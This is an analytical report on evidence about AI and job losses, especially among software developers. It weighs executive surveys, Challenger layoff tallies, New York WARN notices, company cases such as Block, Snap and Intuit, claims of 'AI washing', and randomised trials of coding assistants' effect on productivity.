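In early 2026, the share of executives who linked AI to job cuts ranged from 9% to 99% depending on the survey, even though executives know more than workers about their companies' plans. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives. The other surveys came from the consultancy KPMG (covered in Axios, *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds*, 2026), Duke University (covered in Intelligibberish, *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year*, 2026) and Mercer (covered in Madhyamam, *99% of CEOs expect AI to cause job cuts within two years*).

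| Who answered | What they answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 executives (Harvard Business Review, January 2026) | Cuts already made in anticipation of AI | 21% large, 39% small or moderate |
| The same executives | Large cuts tied to AI actually in use | 2% |
| Chief executives of large US companies (KPMG, March 2026) | AI's effect on their workforce in 2026 | 9% smaller, 36% no change, 55% more hiring |
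| 750 chief financial officers (Duke, March 2026) | AI-related cuts planned for 2026 | 44% |
| 825 senior executives (Mercer, 2026) | At least some job losses from AI within two years | 99% |

Much of the difference comes from the surveys asking different questions. An executive who expects to close one support team would count toward Mercer's 99%, and also toward KPMG's 55% if the company is hiring more engineers than it is losing customer-service workers.

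Most of these percentages are shares of executives, not of jobs. Duke's researchers estimated that the planned cuts would total about 502,000 jobs in 2026. That is nine times the 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025, but only about 0.3% of all US jobs. The ninefold comparison is loose, because the 55,000 are publicly announced cuts, while finance chiefs answering a survey can include cuts their companies will never announce.

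The most direct evidence on the two accounts of job loss comes from the Harvard Business Review survey, in which large cuts made in anticipation of AI were about ten times as common as large cuts tied to AI already in use. In most cases, then, employers cut jobs before anyone knew whether AI could do the work. This favours the cost-cutting account for the cuts made so far. But employers that cut early may turn out to be right, and the survey covered business in general, where AI tools are less mature than in software.

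Some of the anticipatory cuts may also have had other causes. An executive who cut staff because of weak sales can blame AI in a survey as easily as in a statement to investors. Fortune (2026) noted in February that the research firm Forrester also counts premature cuts as "AI-washing", although an employer that makes them may sincerely expect AI to do the work. Brady (2026), in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?*, adds a motive unrelated to investors, which is to make the remaining employees keener to adopt the technology.

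### What executives say AI has done for their own firms

John Graham, who directs the Duke survey, said that the productivity executives see today is "more of a wish than a realized fact". He told Fortune (2026) that companies were doing interesting things with AI, or hoped to soon, but that this was not yet showing up in revenue. Executives estimated larger gains than they could confirm from their accounts, although a real gain can take time to affect revenue, particularly if the company uses it to improve software it does not sell.

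Firms surveyed by S&P Global were more optimistic about output, naming productivity gains and revenue growth as the main benefits of their AI investment. On jobs, the share of large enterprises reporting AI-related reductions was 8 points higher than the share reporting AI-related gains. S&P Global compared this with headcounts at the 1,200 large firms in its index, which fell at 994 firms and rose at 153 between January 2025 and January 2026. These declines were so much more widespread than AI-related reductions that S&P Global concluded AI could not be the only cause.

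AI may be increasing technical hiring. The Linux Foundation (2026) reported that AI had a net positive effect on organisations' technical hiring of 26% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. The foundation sells training and certificates, so it gains if employers believe they need more skilled staff. Its finding could be consistent with S&P Global's, because a company can cut administrative jobs and hire engineers to build the systems that take over that work.

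### Forecasts that came with dates

In his best-known forecast, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment did not rise nearly that much in the first year, but the forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still prove correct. He repeated the claim about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay, again giving it one to five years, which extended that part of the forecast to January 2031.

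Amodei's March 2025 forecast is easier to check. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Monn, in *How to Tell Whether AI Tooling Actually Made Your Team Faster*, cites data from more than 400 companies collected by DX, a firm that measures developers' productivity. Developers at those companies reported that AI wrote 27.4% of their code in early 2026 and 51.9% a quarter later. Amodei was therefore much too early for the industry as a whole, though he was right about some engineers and about the direction. Cherny's suggestion that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026 also looks too early, since companies still use the title with weeks of the year left.

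### Why the share of code written by AI says little about jobs

Technology companies often announce how much of their new code AI writes. A figure such as 75% refers only to writing code, so it doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of a developer's job.

Writing code makes up only 25% to 35% of the software lifecycle, according to Dubach (2026). If coding takes 30% of a developer's time and AI writes three quarters of the code, AI has taken over at most 22.5% of the job. The developer also has to tell the AI what to write and check the result. If that takes half as long as writing the same code by hand, the saving drops to about 11% of the developer's time.

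AI may also write code that nobody would have written otherwise. Suppose a developer used to write 1,000 lines a week, and now writes 500 by hand while AI writes 1,500. AI's share of the code is 75%, but it has taken over only half of what the developer used to write. The other 1,000 lines are extra, and may be useful tests or clutter that someone has to maintain.

The share of code that companies say AI writes also depends on how they count it. One company might report a high share by counting every autocomplete suggestion its developers accept as they work, while another might reach the same share with agents that work alone overnight. The figure can also understate what AI does, because it leaves out debugging, planning and review. A company could need almost as many developers as before even if AI writes all its code, or far fewer if AI writes half the code and does much of the review.

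### How much faster workers say they are

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. A quarter were software engineers and more than a third were academics or PhD students. Most of the others were researchers, founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about how much AI had changed the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

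One of the value questions is close to the replacement account. Respondents estimated how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would have to hire to replace them. If an employee with AI really is worth two without it, an employer could get the same value from half as many people. If the employee is worth 1.4, the employer would need about 29% fewer people.

METR expected AI to increase speed more than value, because people use it for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. It gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The whole week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI, so the academic appears to be almost four times as fast. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and it may add little to the research. The gain in value is more useful to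 an employer deciding how many people to keep.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did probably had stronger views on AI than most. METR's own staff, who know its earlier research on how people misjudge their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Developers in METR's early 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average.

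In February, METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, to avoid relying on people's impressions. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks the staff gave to the tool. METR treats even these as an upper limit on the real gain, because people who do some tasks ten times as fast do not create ten times as much value.

Self-reports are the best available evidence of fears and plans, which nobody else can observe directly. They are much weaker evidence of productivity, because respondents have to guess what they would have produced without AI. They may still show the direction of change if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. But they gave all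 three figures in the same survey, so the rise may partly reflect a belief that AI keeps improving. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecast with what they later report.

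## Layoff announcements, legal filings and company cases

Executives answer surveys privately, but a company that lays people off has to explain itself to its staff, its investors and, in some states, the labour department. It has different things to gain or lose with each. The most widely quoted US figures on AI and job losses come from adding up the reasons employers give in public for layoffs.

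### How Challenger counts job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. It publishes a monthly tally of the job cuts that US employers announce. The figures go back to 1989, and the firm has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. Its researchers use sources such as public statements and government filings, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Job cuts driven by AI may be underreported* (2025).

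Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) counts each announced job cut under one of 21 reasons, including market conditions, restructuring, closings, cost-cutting and AI, and the figures for these reasons add up to exactly the month's total of 60,620. Cuts by a company that uses AI to lower its wage bill therefore count under AI or cost-cutting, but not both. This limits what the tally can show about AI and cost-cutting as explanations for job losses, because both apply in such a case.

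Challenger counts planned job cuts rather than completed ones. The total includes workers who accept early retirement, and CME Group (2026) warns that the total does not separate layoffs due soon from those due much later. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI as one reason. A plan like that can enter the count in a single month even if the jobs disappear over four years.

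Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was 21% of all the cuts they announced, and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. In November, they attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, or 28% of that month's total.

Announced cuts for all reasons, by contrast, fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same months of 2026, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). More than half of the fall came from government, which had announced very large reductions in 2025 under the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. Outside government, announced cuts fell by between a fifth and a quarter.

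Subtracting Challenger's running totals from one another shows how unevenly the AI-attributed cuts arrived over the year.

| Period in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 32% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
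| November | 20,992 | 28% |

May's figure was the highest since Challenger began tracking AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). AI-attributed cuts fell by 97% between May and October while AI models kept improving, so the models' ability to do people's work cannot explain the fall. A better explanation is that a few large employers account for much of each month's figure. The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February and credited AI. Challenger's percentages for January imply that employers attributed only about 4,700 cuts to AI that February, so if Challenger counted Block's layoffs among them, one chief executive's statement accounted for most of the month's total.

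Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts by the end of November, more than any other industry and 16% more than a year earlier. That figure includes cuts made for any reason, not just AI, and covers salespeople and recruiters as well as developers. It excludes developers at banks, retailers and governments. In May, technology companies also announced plans to fill 11,250 positions, the most of any industry.

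### Why a stated reason is not a cause

Employers' statements about AI have changed faster than its capabilities. Employers attributed 75 cuts to AI in the first half of 2025 and about 54,800 in the second half. Part of the jump may come from relabeling. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) listed another 20,000 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a heading that had almost disappeared by 2026. If those cuts were about AI and stayed under the old heading, AI-attributed cuts grew by about 90% over the following year, not 160%.

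In 2023 and 2024, employers had good reason not to attribute job cuts to AI. When IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2023 that the company planned to pause hiring for jobs that AI could soon do, IBM drew a lot of criticism. Constantz (2024), in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*, quoted Andrew Challenger, a senior executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as saying that companies would rather "go under the radar" than face weeks of headlines. He thought his firm's count of about 4,600 AI-attributed cuts was certainly too low. By 2026 chief executives were announcing such cuts themselves, and most commentators suspected that the count was too high. The count may have been too low in 2024 and too high in 2026, in which case the figures overstate how fast AI's real effect has grown.

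Constantz reported that the AI heading included both cuts made because the technology had replaced tasks and cuts made to free up money for hiring people with AI skills. The file-storage company Dropbox, for example, let staff go to make room for AI specialists. AI can also lead to job losses without doing any of the employees' work, when customers use it instead of the company's product. This happened at Chegg, which sells homework help, and at Stack Overflow.

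Even at face value, the job cuts attributed to AI are a small share of US job losses. The research firm Oxford Economics reported in January 2026 that 1.5 to 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs in any given month. AI-attributed cuts have averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1% of that total. In *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, said her firm did not see AI replacing workers en masse in labour market data. This evidence doesn't settle much about software developers, who are a small part of the workforce and could lose many jobs without noticeably changing national totals.

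### New York's checkbox

New York asks employers about AI when they give notice of large layoffs. The state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires 90 days' notice for layoffs of 250 or more full-time employees, and of 25 or more if they make up at least a third of the staff at a site, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). Since March 2025, employers must also state in the notice whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, name the technology.

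In the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) noted that the filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools. When Narayanan and Kapoor asked the state's labour department for an update in late May 2026, one company, the coffee company Nespresso, had ticked it. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by all notices, or 0.2%.

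Challenger's researchers put AI's share of announced cuts at 4.5% for 2025 and 22% for the first five months of 2026. If AI had contributed to even 5% of the layoffs in New York's notices, employers should have ticked the box for about 1,250 workers. Challenger covers the whole country, while New York's notices cover only larger layoffs in one state. But New York has many banks, media companies and technology offices, which one would expect to adopt AI early, so geography is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

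The National Law Review (2026) gives two possible explanations: AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it is and employers aren't reporting it. Employers have some reason not to report it. In remarks to Bloomberg reproduced in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells layoff-management software, said that attributing a layoff to AI carries real reputational risk. Employers may also expect each report of an AI-related layoff to strengthen the case for regulating AI at work. Naming a technology on the form also gives former employees something specific to dispute.

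The same company has the opposite incentive when it talks to investors. Constantz gave the delivery company UPS as an example. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said early in 2024 that new technologies, including AI, had helped make its largest-ever layoffs possible, citing salespeople who no longer had to ask pricing experts for help. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives on the company's earnings call had not explicitly linked AI to the layoffs.

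A company can honestly tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI and still reasonably leave the New York box blank, though. If it cuts 500 jobs to pay for data centres, AI is the reason for the cuts, but no automation has taken over the work. The same applies if it cuts jobs in anticipation of automation that doesn't exist yet. If most AI-attributed cuts are of these kinds, the New York notices are the more accurate guide to how many workers have been replaced, while Challenger's figures better reflect how many jobs companies are giving up for the sake of AI.

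The wording of the question may also affect employers' answers. "Technological innovation or automation" could cover a warehouse robot or a new payroll system, and an employer might not think of a coding assistant as either. In January 2026 a New York state senator introduced *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would require employers to disclose AI or automation as a factor in workforce reductions. Even a well-worded question would miss employers that shrink by not replacing people who leave, since they have no layoff to report.

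### Block, Snap and Intuit

Narayanan and Kapoor examined three software layoffs from the first half of 2026 and concluded that stories of AI-driven mass layoffs in software look like AI washing.

Block runs the payment services Square and Cash App. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey said in February that AI had made "smaller and flatter teams" possible, and cited improvements in AI models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it was under massive financial pressure. A company in that position would probably have cut jobs even without AI.

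Staff who had used the AI tools disagreed with Dorsey about what the tools could do. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, wrote that Block had pushed AI on everyone and that she saw "very limited gains in productivity". She quit, turning down a 75% pay rise offered to keep her. Other employees also told reporters that AI could do much less at Block than Dorsey seemed to think. These employees were not neutral, since they had just seen colleagues lose their jobs, and Takeda could speak only for the work she saw. But she had no obvious financial reason to criticise the tools, since she gave up the pay rise.

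The size of the cut is also hard to explain by what AI could do at the time. Takeda put it at 40% of the workforce, so each remaining employee would have to produce two thirds more to keep output the same. Amodei, who has reason to rate coding tools highly, estimated in the same month that they were speeding up work by 15% to 20%. A 20% gain would let a company maintain its output with 17% fewer people. Unless Block's tools produced several times the gain Amodei estimated, over-hiring or a decision to do less must explain most of the cut.

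In April, Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people. In a memo to staff, its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. Figures from other companies show that AI can generate a high share of code while saving developers little time. Snap also had a more ordinary reason to cut jobs. It has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, its share price had fallen more than 30% in 2026, and the activist investor Irenic had just published a letter demanding that it cut costs.

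Narayanan and Kapoor add that the job losses at Snap do not fit an AI explanation. About 150 were in the augmented-reality division and covered many different roles. If AI were doing the work, they argue, the cuts would fall on programmers and other highly exposed jobs throughout the company, not on everyone in one unit. This is a good test, but they apply it to only about 15% of the layoffs, and the other 850 could include many programmers. The activist's letter is stronger evidence because it gave Snap a reason to cut costs regardless of whether AI worked.

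Intuit, which makes the TurboTax and QuickBooks accounting software, announced about 3,000 cuts in May, 17% of its workforce. It announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and news outlets presented the layoffs as a restructuring around AI. But the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management and jobs that mostly involved coordinating other people. Because journalists supplied the AI explanation, this was not AI washing by the company. However, a tally of AI layoffs based on news reports could include cuts like these, which the employer attributes to something else.

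Intuit's denial is not proof either, since the company sells software to small businesses and has reasons not to look like it replaces people with machines. Dorsey also said that smaller teams with AI would need less coordination. But Intuit was not under the kind of investor pressure that Snap was, and companies gave the same explanation for layoffs, too many managers, long before AI.

The three companies' later hiring will be better evidence of whether AI replaced workers than what their chief executives said when they made the cuts. At Klarna, the Swedish payments company, for example, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski froze hiring in late 2023, saying that tools such as ChatGPT meant that "we need fewer people to do the same thing". In May 2025, Klarna slowed its AI-driven job cuts after concluding that it had gone too far, the Ohio Society of CPAs noted. The original announcement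 alone would have made this look like a case of replacement.

### Companies where AI did the work, or added to it

Steady output after a layoff shows that AI has taken over developers' work only if the company had no surplus developers and did not move the work to contractors or cheaper offices abroad. Block hired so heavily during the pandemic that Dorsey's claim is hard to test, though he may be partly right.

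Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, makes a stronger case that AI has replaced workers, though in customer support rather than software development. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents now handle much of the work. According to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, the economist Fabian Stephany thought this plausible, since answering customers' questions online is close to what current AI can do. Salesforce also sells AI agents to other companies, so the announcement helped advertise its products. But unlike Dorsey, Benioff named the task, the technology and the number of staff before and after, so others can check his claim against the service customers receive.

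Salesforce's support cuts show that AI can remove jobs at a software company, but they are a poor guide to what the same company would do if its developers became twice as productive. The number of support queries depends on how many customers a company has and how often something goes wrong, so cheaper answers do not create many more queries. In the headcount formula, e is low, and even a modest gain in productivity reduces employment. Demand for new software features may respond much more to a fall in cost.

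Andy Challenger said at the start of April that AI was already replacing roles at technology companies, "where AI can replace coding functions", while in other industries it was causing job losses though it could not yet replace the jobs completely. He reads more layoff announcements than almost anyone, but they rarely give enough detail to establish that AI took over the coding. Raymond and Dillon's estimate that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29% is much better evidence because it does not rely on what employers said, but it concerns posts that companies never filled.

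Evidence that AI has added jobs also comes mainly from groups of companies. The Irish Times (2026), in an article from the Financial Times, cited research that found companies using AI most intensively had hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it. Like the early buyers of Copilot, these companies may have been growing already, so AI may not have caused the extra hiring. The figure also covers all workers, not only developers. Showing that AI added developer jobs at one company would require an example of a project that managers rejected as too expensive, then approved once coding tools made it cheaper.

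### How strong the evidence for AI washing is

Few people in these debates doubt that some employers engage in AI washing, or exaggerating the role of AI in layoffs. How many do so is harder to say, because they have no reason to admit it and the usual sources are weaker than their frequent citation suggests.

Oxford Economics made the best-known case for doubting that AI is replacing workers on a large scale, in a briefing on 7 January 2026. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the argument. Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, 4.5% of the total, and market and economic conditions for 245,000. The briefing argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and in general it wasn't. Oxford Economics suspected that some companies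 were "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story".

The absence of a productivity boom is good evidence that AI was not replacing millions of people, but it is almost no evidence of whether the employers who blamed AI for 55,000 cuts were telling the truth. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so even if AI had taken over all 55,000 jobs, national productivity would have risen by only about 0.03%, far too little to notice. Oxford Economics wrote only that it "suspects" AI washing, and it did so before the surge in AI-attributed cuts that spring.

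J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, talks to companies that are planning AI-related layoffs. He says that when Forrester asks whether they have a mature, tested AI application ready to do the work, nine times out of ten they say no and haven't even started on one. This is more direct evidence than anything in the national statistics, because it concerns what companies have built. But "nine times out of ten" is his summary of conversations, not a count, and companies that seek Forrester's advice may be less prepared than others. His account also describes companies cutting jobs in anticipation of AI more than companies using AI as a false excuse.

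Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at the Wharton School, draws the same distinction from the wording of announcements. He told Lichtenberg that the headline may credit AI, but the company often writes that it *expects* AI to cover the work. He thinks executives say this because they believe investors want to hear it. Cappelli also described research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share price and never carried out. Share prices stopped rising after such announcements a few decades ago, once investors noticed.

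Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because stakeholders respond better to it than to financial constraints. This is the weakest figure here, though the only one that comes from people describing their own behaviour. The survey was run by ResumeTemplates, a provider of CV templates whose regular polls about layoffs attract press coverage and visitors. In November 2026, as EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) reported, the company found that 56% of US managers expected their employers to cut staff early in 2027, at a time when announced job cuts were 44% lower than the year before. The managers may be right about 2027, but such a poll does not measure the labour market.

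The survey question is also about emphasis, so the 59% would include a manager who cut ten jobs, two because of AI and eight because of falling sales, and talked mainly about the two. It would also include a manager who made up the AI explanation entirely. The survey is reasonable evidence that many managers think AI sounds better than money trouble, but poor evidence of how many cuts attributed to AI have nothing to do with it.

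Investors do not seem to reward AI layoffs much. The Financial Times examined announcements from the previous year and found that fewer than half of AI-related job cuts led to a rise in the share price the next day. Companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index over the next 30 trading days. Block and Cisco, whose shares rose sharply, were among the exceptions. Many of the companies were software firms whose shares were already falling because investors feared competition from AI, so the announcements may not have caused the poor performance. Still, the results weaken the idea that executives blame AI because doing so reliably raises the share price. They may do it because Block's success was so conspicuous, or because admitting to weak sales would have been worse.

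Executives also seem to expect AI to cut fewer jobs in private than they announce in public. The Irish Times cited a February working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, in which executives in the US and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by only 0.7% over three years. Many of those executives run companies that have announced no AI layoffs, so the average could hide large cuts at a few firms. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, does not find the big layoff announcements credible, but thinks AI has allowed companies to get away with hiring fewer people than usual.

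### Cutting jobs to pay for AI

Some employers, including Microsoft and Meta, say they are cutting jobs to spend the money on AI. Atlassian, which makes tools that developers use to track their work, said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would help it "self-fund further investment in AI". Autodesk, which makes design software, announced 1,000 job losses in January and said it was redirecting investment towards AI. Oracle has cut 21,000 roles this year while increasing its investment in AI. Andy Challenger said in a statement on April's job cuts, reported in CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026), that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, the money for them is going to AI.

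Some companies cut jobs so that they can spend more on AI. Without that spending, the employees would probably still be there. This is not AI washing, because the stated reason is true, and it is not replacement, because nobody claims that AI has taken over the work. The company may divide the work among the remaining employees or drop it, as Meta did when it cut about 1,000 jobs from its virtual-reality division in January and moved the money to AI devices.

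Autodesk's job cuts were mostly in sales, and Meta's were in a single product division. Neither is where an employer would start cutting if AI were doing the programming. CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* quotes a similar observation, that many current layoffs move resources from one product to another and have little to do with the departing workers' skills or whether software could copy those skills.

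A strategist who had worked at Oracle for more than a decade told the Financial Times that managers had pressed staff to use AI, and that she believed the staff were training their own replacement. She is in a legal dispute with the company and asked the newspaper not to print her real name. Her account could be consistent with the company's spending plans, since a company may cut an employee's job to save money now and hope that the AI tools she helped to introduce will do some of the work later.

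At the largest companies, layoffs can pay for only a small part of AI spending. Amazon announced 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Its capital spending rose from $53 billion in 2023 to $133 billion in 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was planning about $200 billion for 2026. Even if each lost job had cost the company $250,000 a year, a high estimate, the cuts would save $7.5 billion a year, about a ninth of the $67 billion increase planned for 2026.

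On the same assumption, the 1,600 cuts at Atlassian, a smaller software company, would free $400 million a year, which could pay for a great deal of AI research and computing. Funding AI is therefore a more convincing motive at companies like Atlassian than at Amazon, which may have wanted just as much to show investors some restraint or to reduce management. Jobs cut to fund AI are also more likely to return than jobs that AI has taken over, because the company still has work for those staff and can afford them again if the spending pays off or stops.

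## Controlled experiments: does AI make developers faster?

When a company blames layoffs on AI, its announcement is poor evidence that developers have become faster, because the company has its own reasons for saying that AI works. Randomised trials, in which researchers time the work or count the results themselves, are much better evidence of whether AI speeds developers up, which is the first step in the argument that it replaces them. But the tools have changed faster than researchers can run trials, and most published results concern autocomplete and chat.

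### Autocomplete in the laboratory and at three companies

In the best-known early trial, researchers working with GitHub asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time on average than those without it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89% for that reduction, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the result later appeared in marketing.

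Google ran a similar trial with its own engineers in 2024 and published it as *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). In *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, a review of the evidence, the German team leader Thomas (2026) reports that the 96 engineers averaged 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. That is 16% less time, although people usually quote the study's figure of 21%. Google's researchers warned that their confidence interval was large.

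Both trials used a single set exercise. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary jobs. It analysed Copilot trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer had run on their own staff to help decide how widely to adopt it. Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers from September 2022, and Accenture offered it to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July 2023. The manufacturer invited all its developers within a few weeks, but in random order.

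Among 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from about 6% to about 46%. Copilot probably helped, but the true gain could be barely noticeable to a manager or large enough for two developers to do the work of nearly three.

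The intervals for the separate companies, calculated in the same way, are wider still.

| Company | Change in completed pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Anonymous manufacturer | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's interval excludes zero. Cui and colleagues give more weight to more precise results when they combine the trials, so Microsoft's trial gets about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer's only 6%. Two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

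The estimates are imprecise partly because developers complete pull requests irregularly. Microsoft developers completed none in 63% of weeks, and Accenture developers completed none in 87%. Many invited developers also ignored the tool. Only 8.5% of those invited at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails five months later.

Cui and colleagues estimate the effect on people who actually used Copilot by essentially dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. If the invited group produced 10% more, and its members were 40 percentage points more likely to use Copilot, the gain per user would be 25%. The division also magnifies any random difference between the groups.

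Accenture abandoned a second trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The rough estimate from its remaining data is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this estimate lowers the combined gain to 21%, with an interval from about 2% to 41%.

Less experienced developers seemed to gain the most. At Microsoft, the only company that supplied data on tenure and seniority, pull requests rose by 39% among developers with less than the median time at the company and by 13% among the rest. They rose by 40% among junior staff and 7% among senior staff. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, Copilot makes each junior developer worth more to an employer, but it also lets the employer get the same junior work done with fewer of them.

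Thomas summarises another workplace trial, *Dear diary*, in which Hadley, Butler and colleagues followed 106 developers at a large software company for three weeks. They found no measurable change in the number of pull requests or the time spent, yet 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work. Three weeks is too short to rule out a modest gain, especially when weekly output varies so much.

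### Whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain

Time saved in writing code is worth less if the next person to change it needs longer. Among Copilot users at Accenture, the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by about 17%, a possible sign of trouble, though the share hardly changed at Microsoft.

Borg and colleagues ran a two-phase trial in late 2024 to test whether AI-assisted code was harder for other developers to change. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Copilot was the most common single assistant, but more people used chat-based tools overall. In the second phase, new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

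Developers who inherited AI-assisted code finished slightly sooner than those who inherited code written without AI. Their code also scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, an automatic rating that deducts points for patterns known to make code hard to work with. Neither difference was statistically significant overall. The developers who used AI in the first phase took 30.7% less time at the median, so they saved time with no clear sign that they made the next developers' work harder.

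The result removes one reason to doubt claims that AI replaces developers, though only for small pieces of work. Each program changed hands once, but developers usually complain about code that many people have altered over several years. Borg and colleagues recommend studying "code bloat" from generating too much code and "cognitive debt", which builds up when developers put less thought into what they produce. The lead author works for CodeScene, which makes the CodeHealth rating. The trial took place before agents could write whole features unattended.

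Developers who use AI may lose understanding even when the code is good. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored lower on a comprehension test and did not finish significantly sooner. The exception was people who asked the AI for explanations instead of having it write the code. The finding runs against Anthropic's commercial interest. A team that delegates most of its coding to AI could end up with too few people able to check the results, which matters as long as review is the bottleneck.

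### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) designed METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, to fix two weaknesses in earlier work. They argued that the web-server exercise was unlike most software development and probably resembled code in the AI's training data. They also argued that pull request counts can rise without more work getting done, because developers may split one change into several or accept longer code that does the same thing. METR therefore timed real tasks that developers had defined before random assignment determined whether they could use AI.

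The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks of up to two hours, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

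Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, so the study tested chat and early interactive agents. METR compared each developer's AI-allowed tasks with the same developer's other tasks, so it could learn something from only 16 people.

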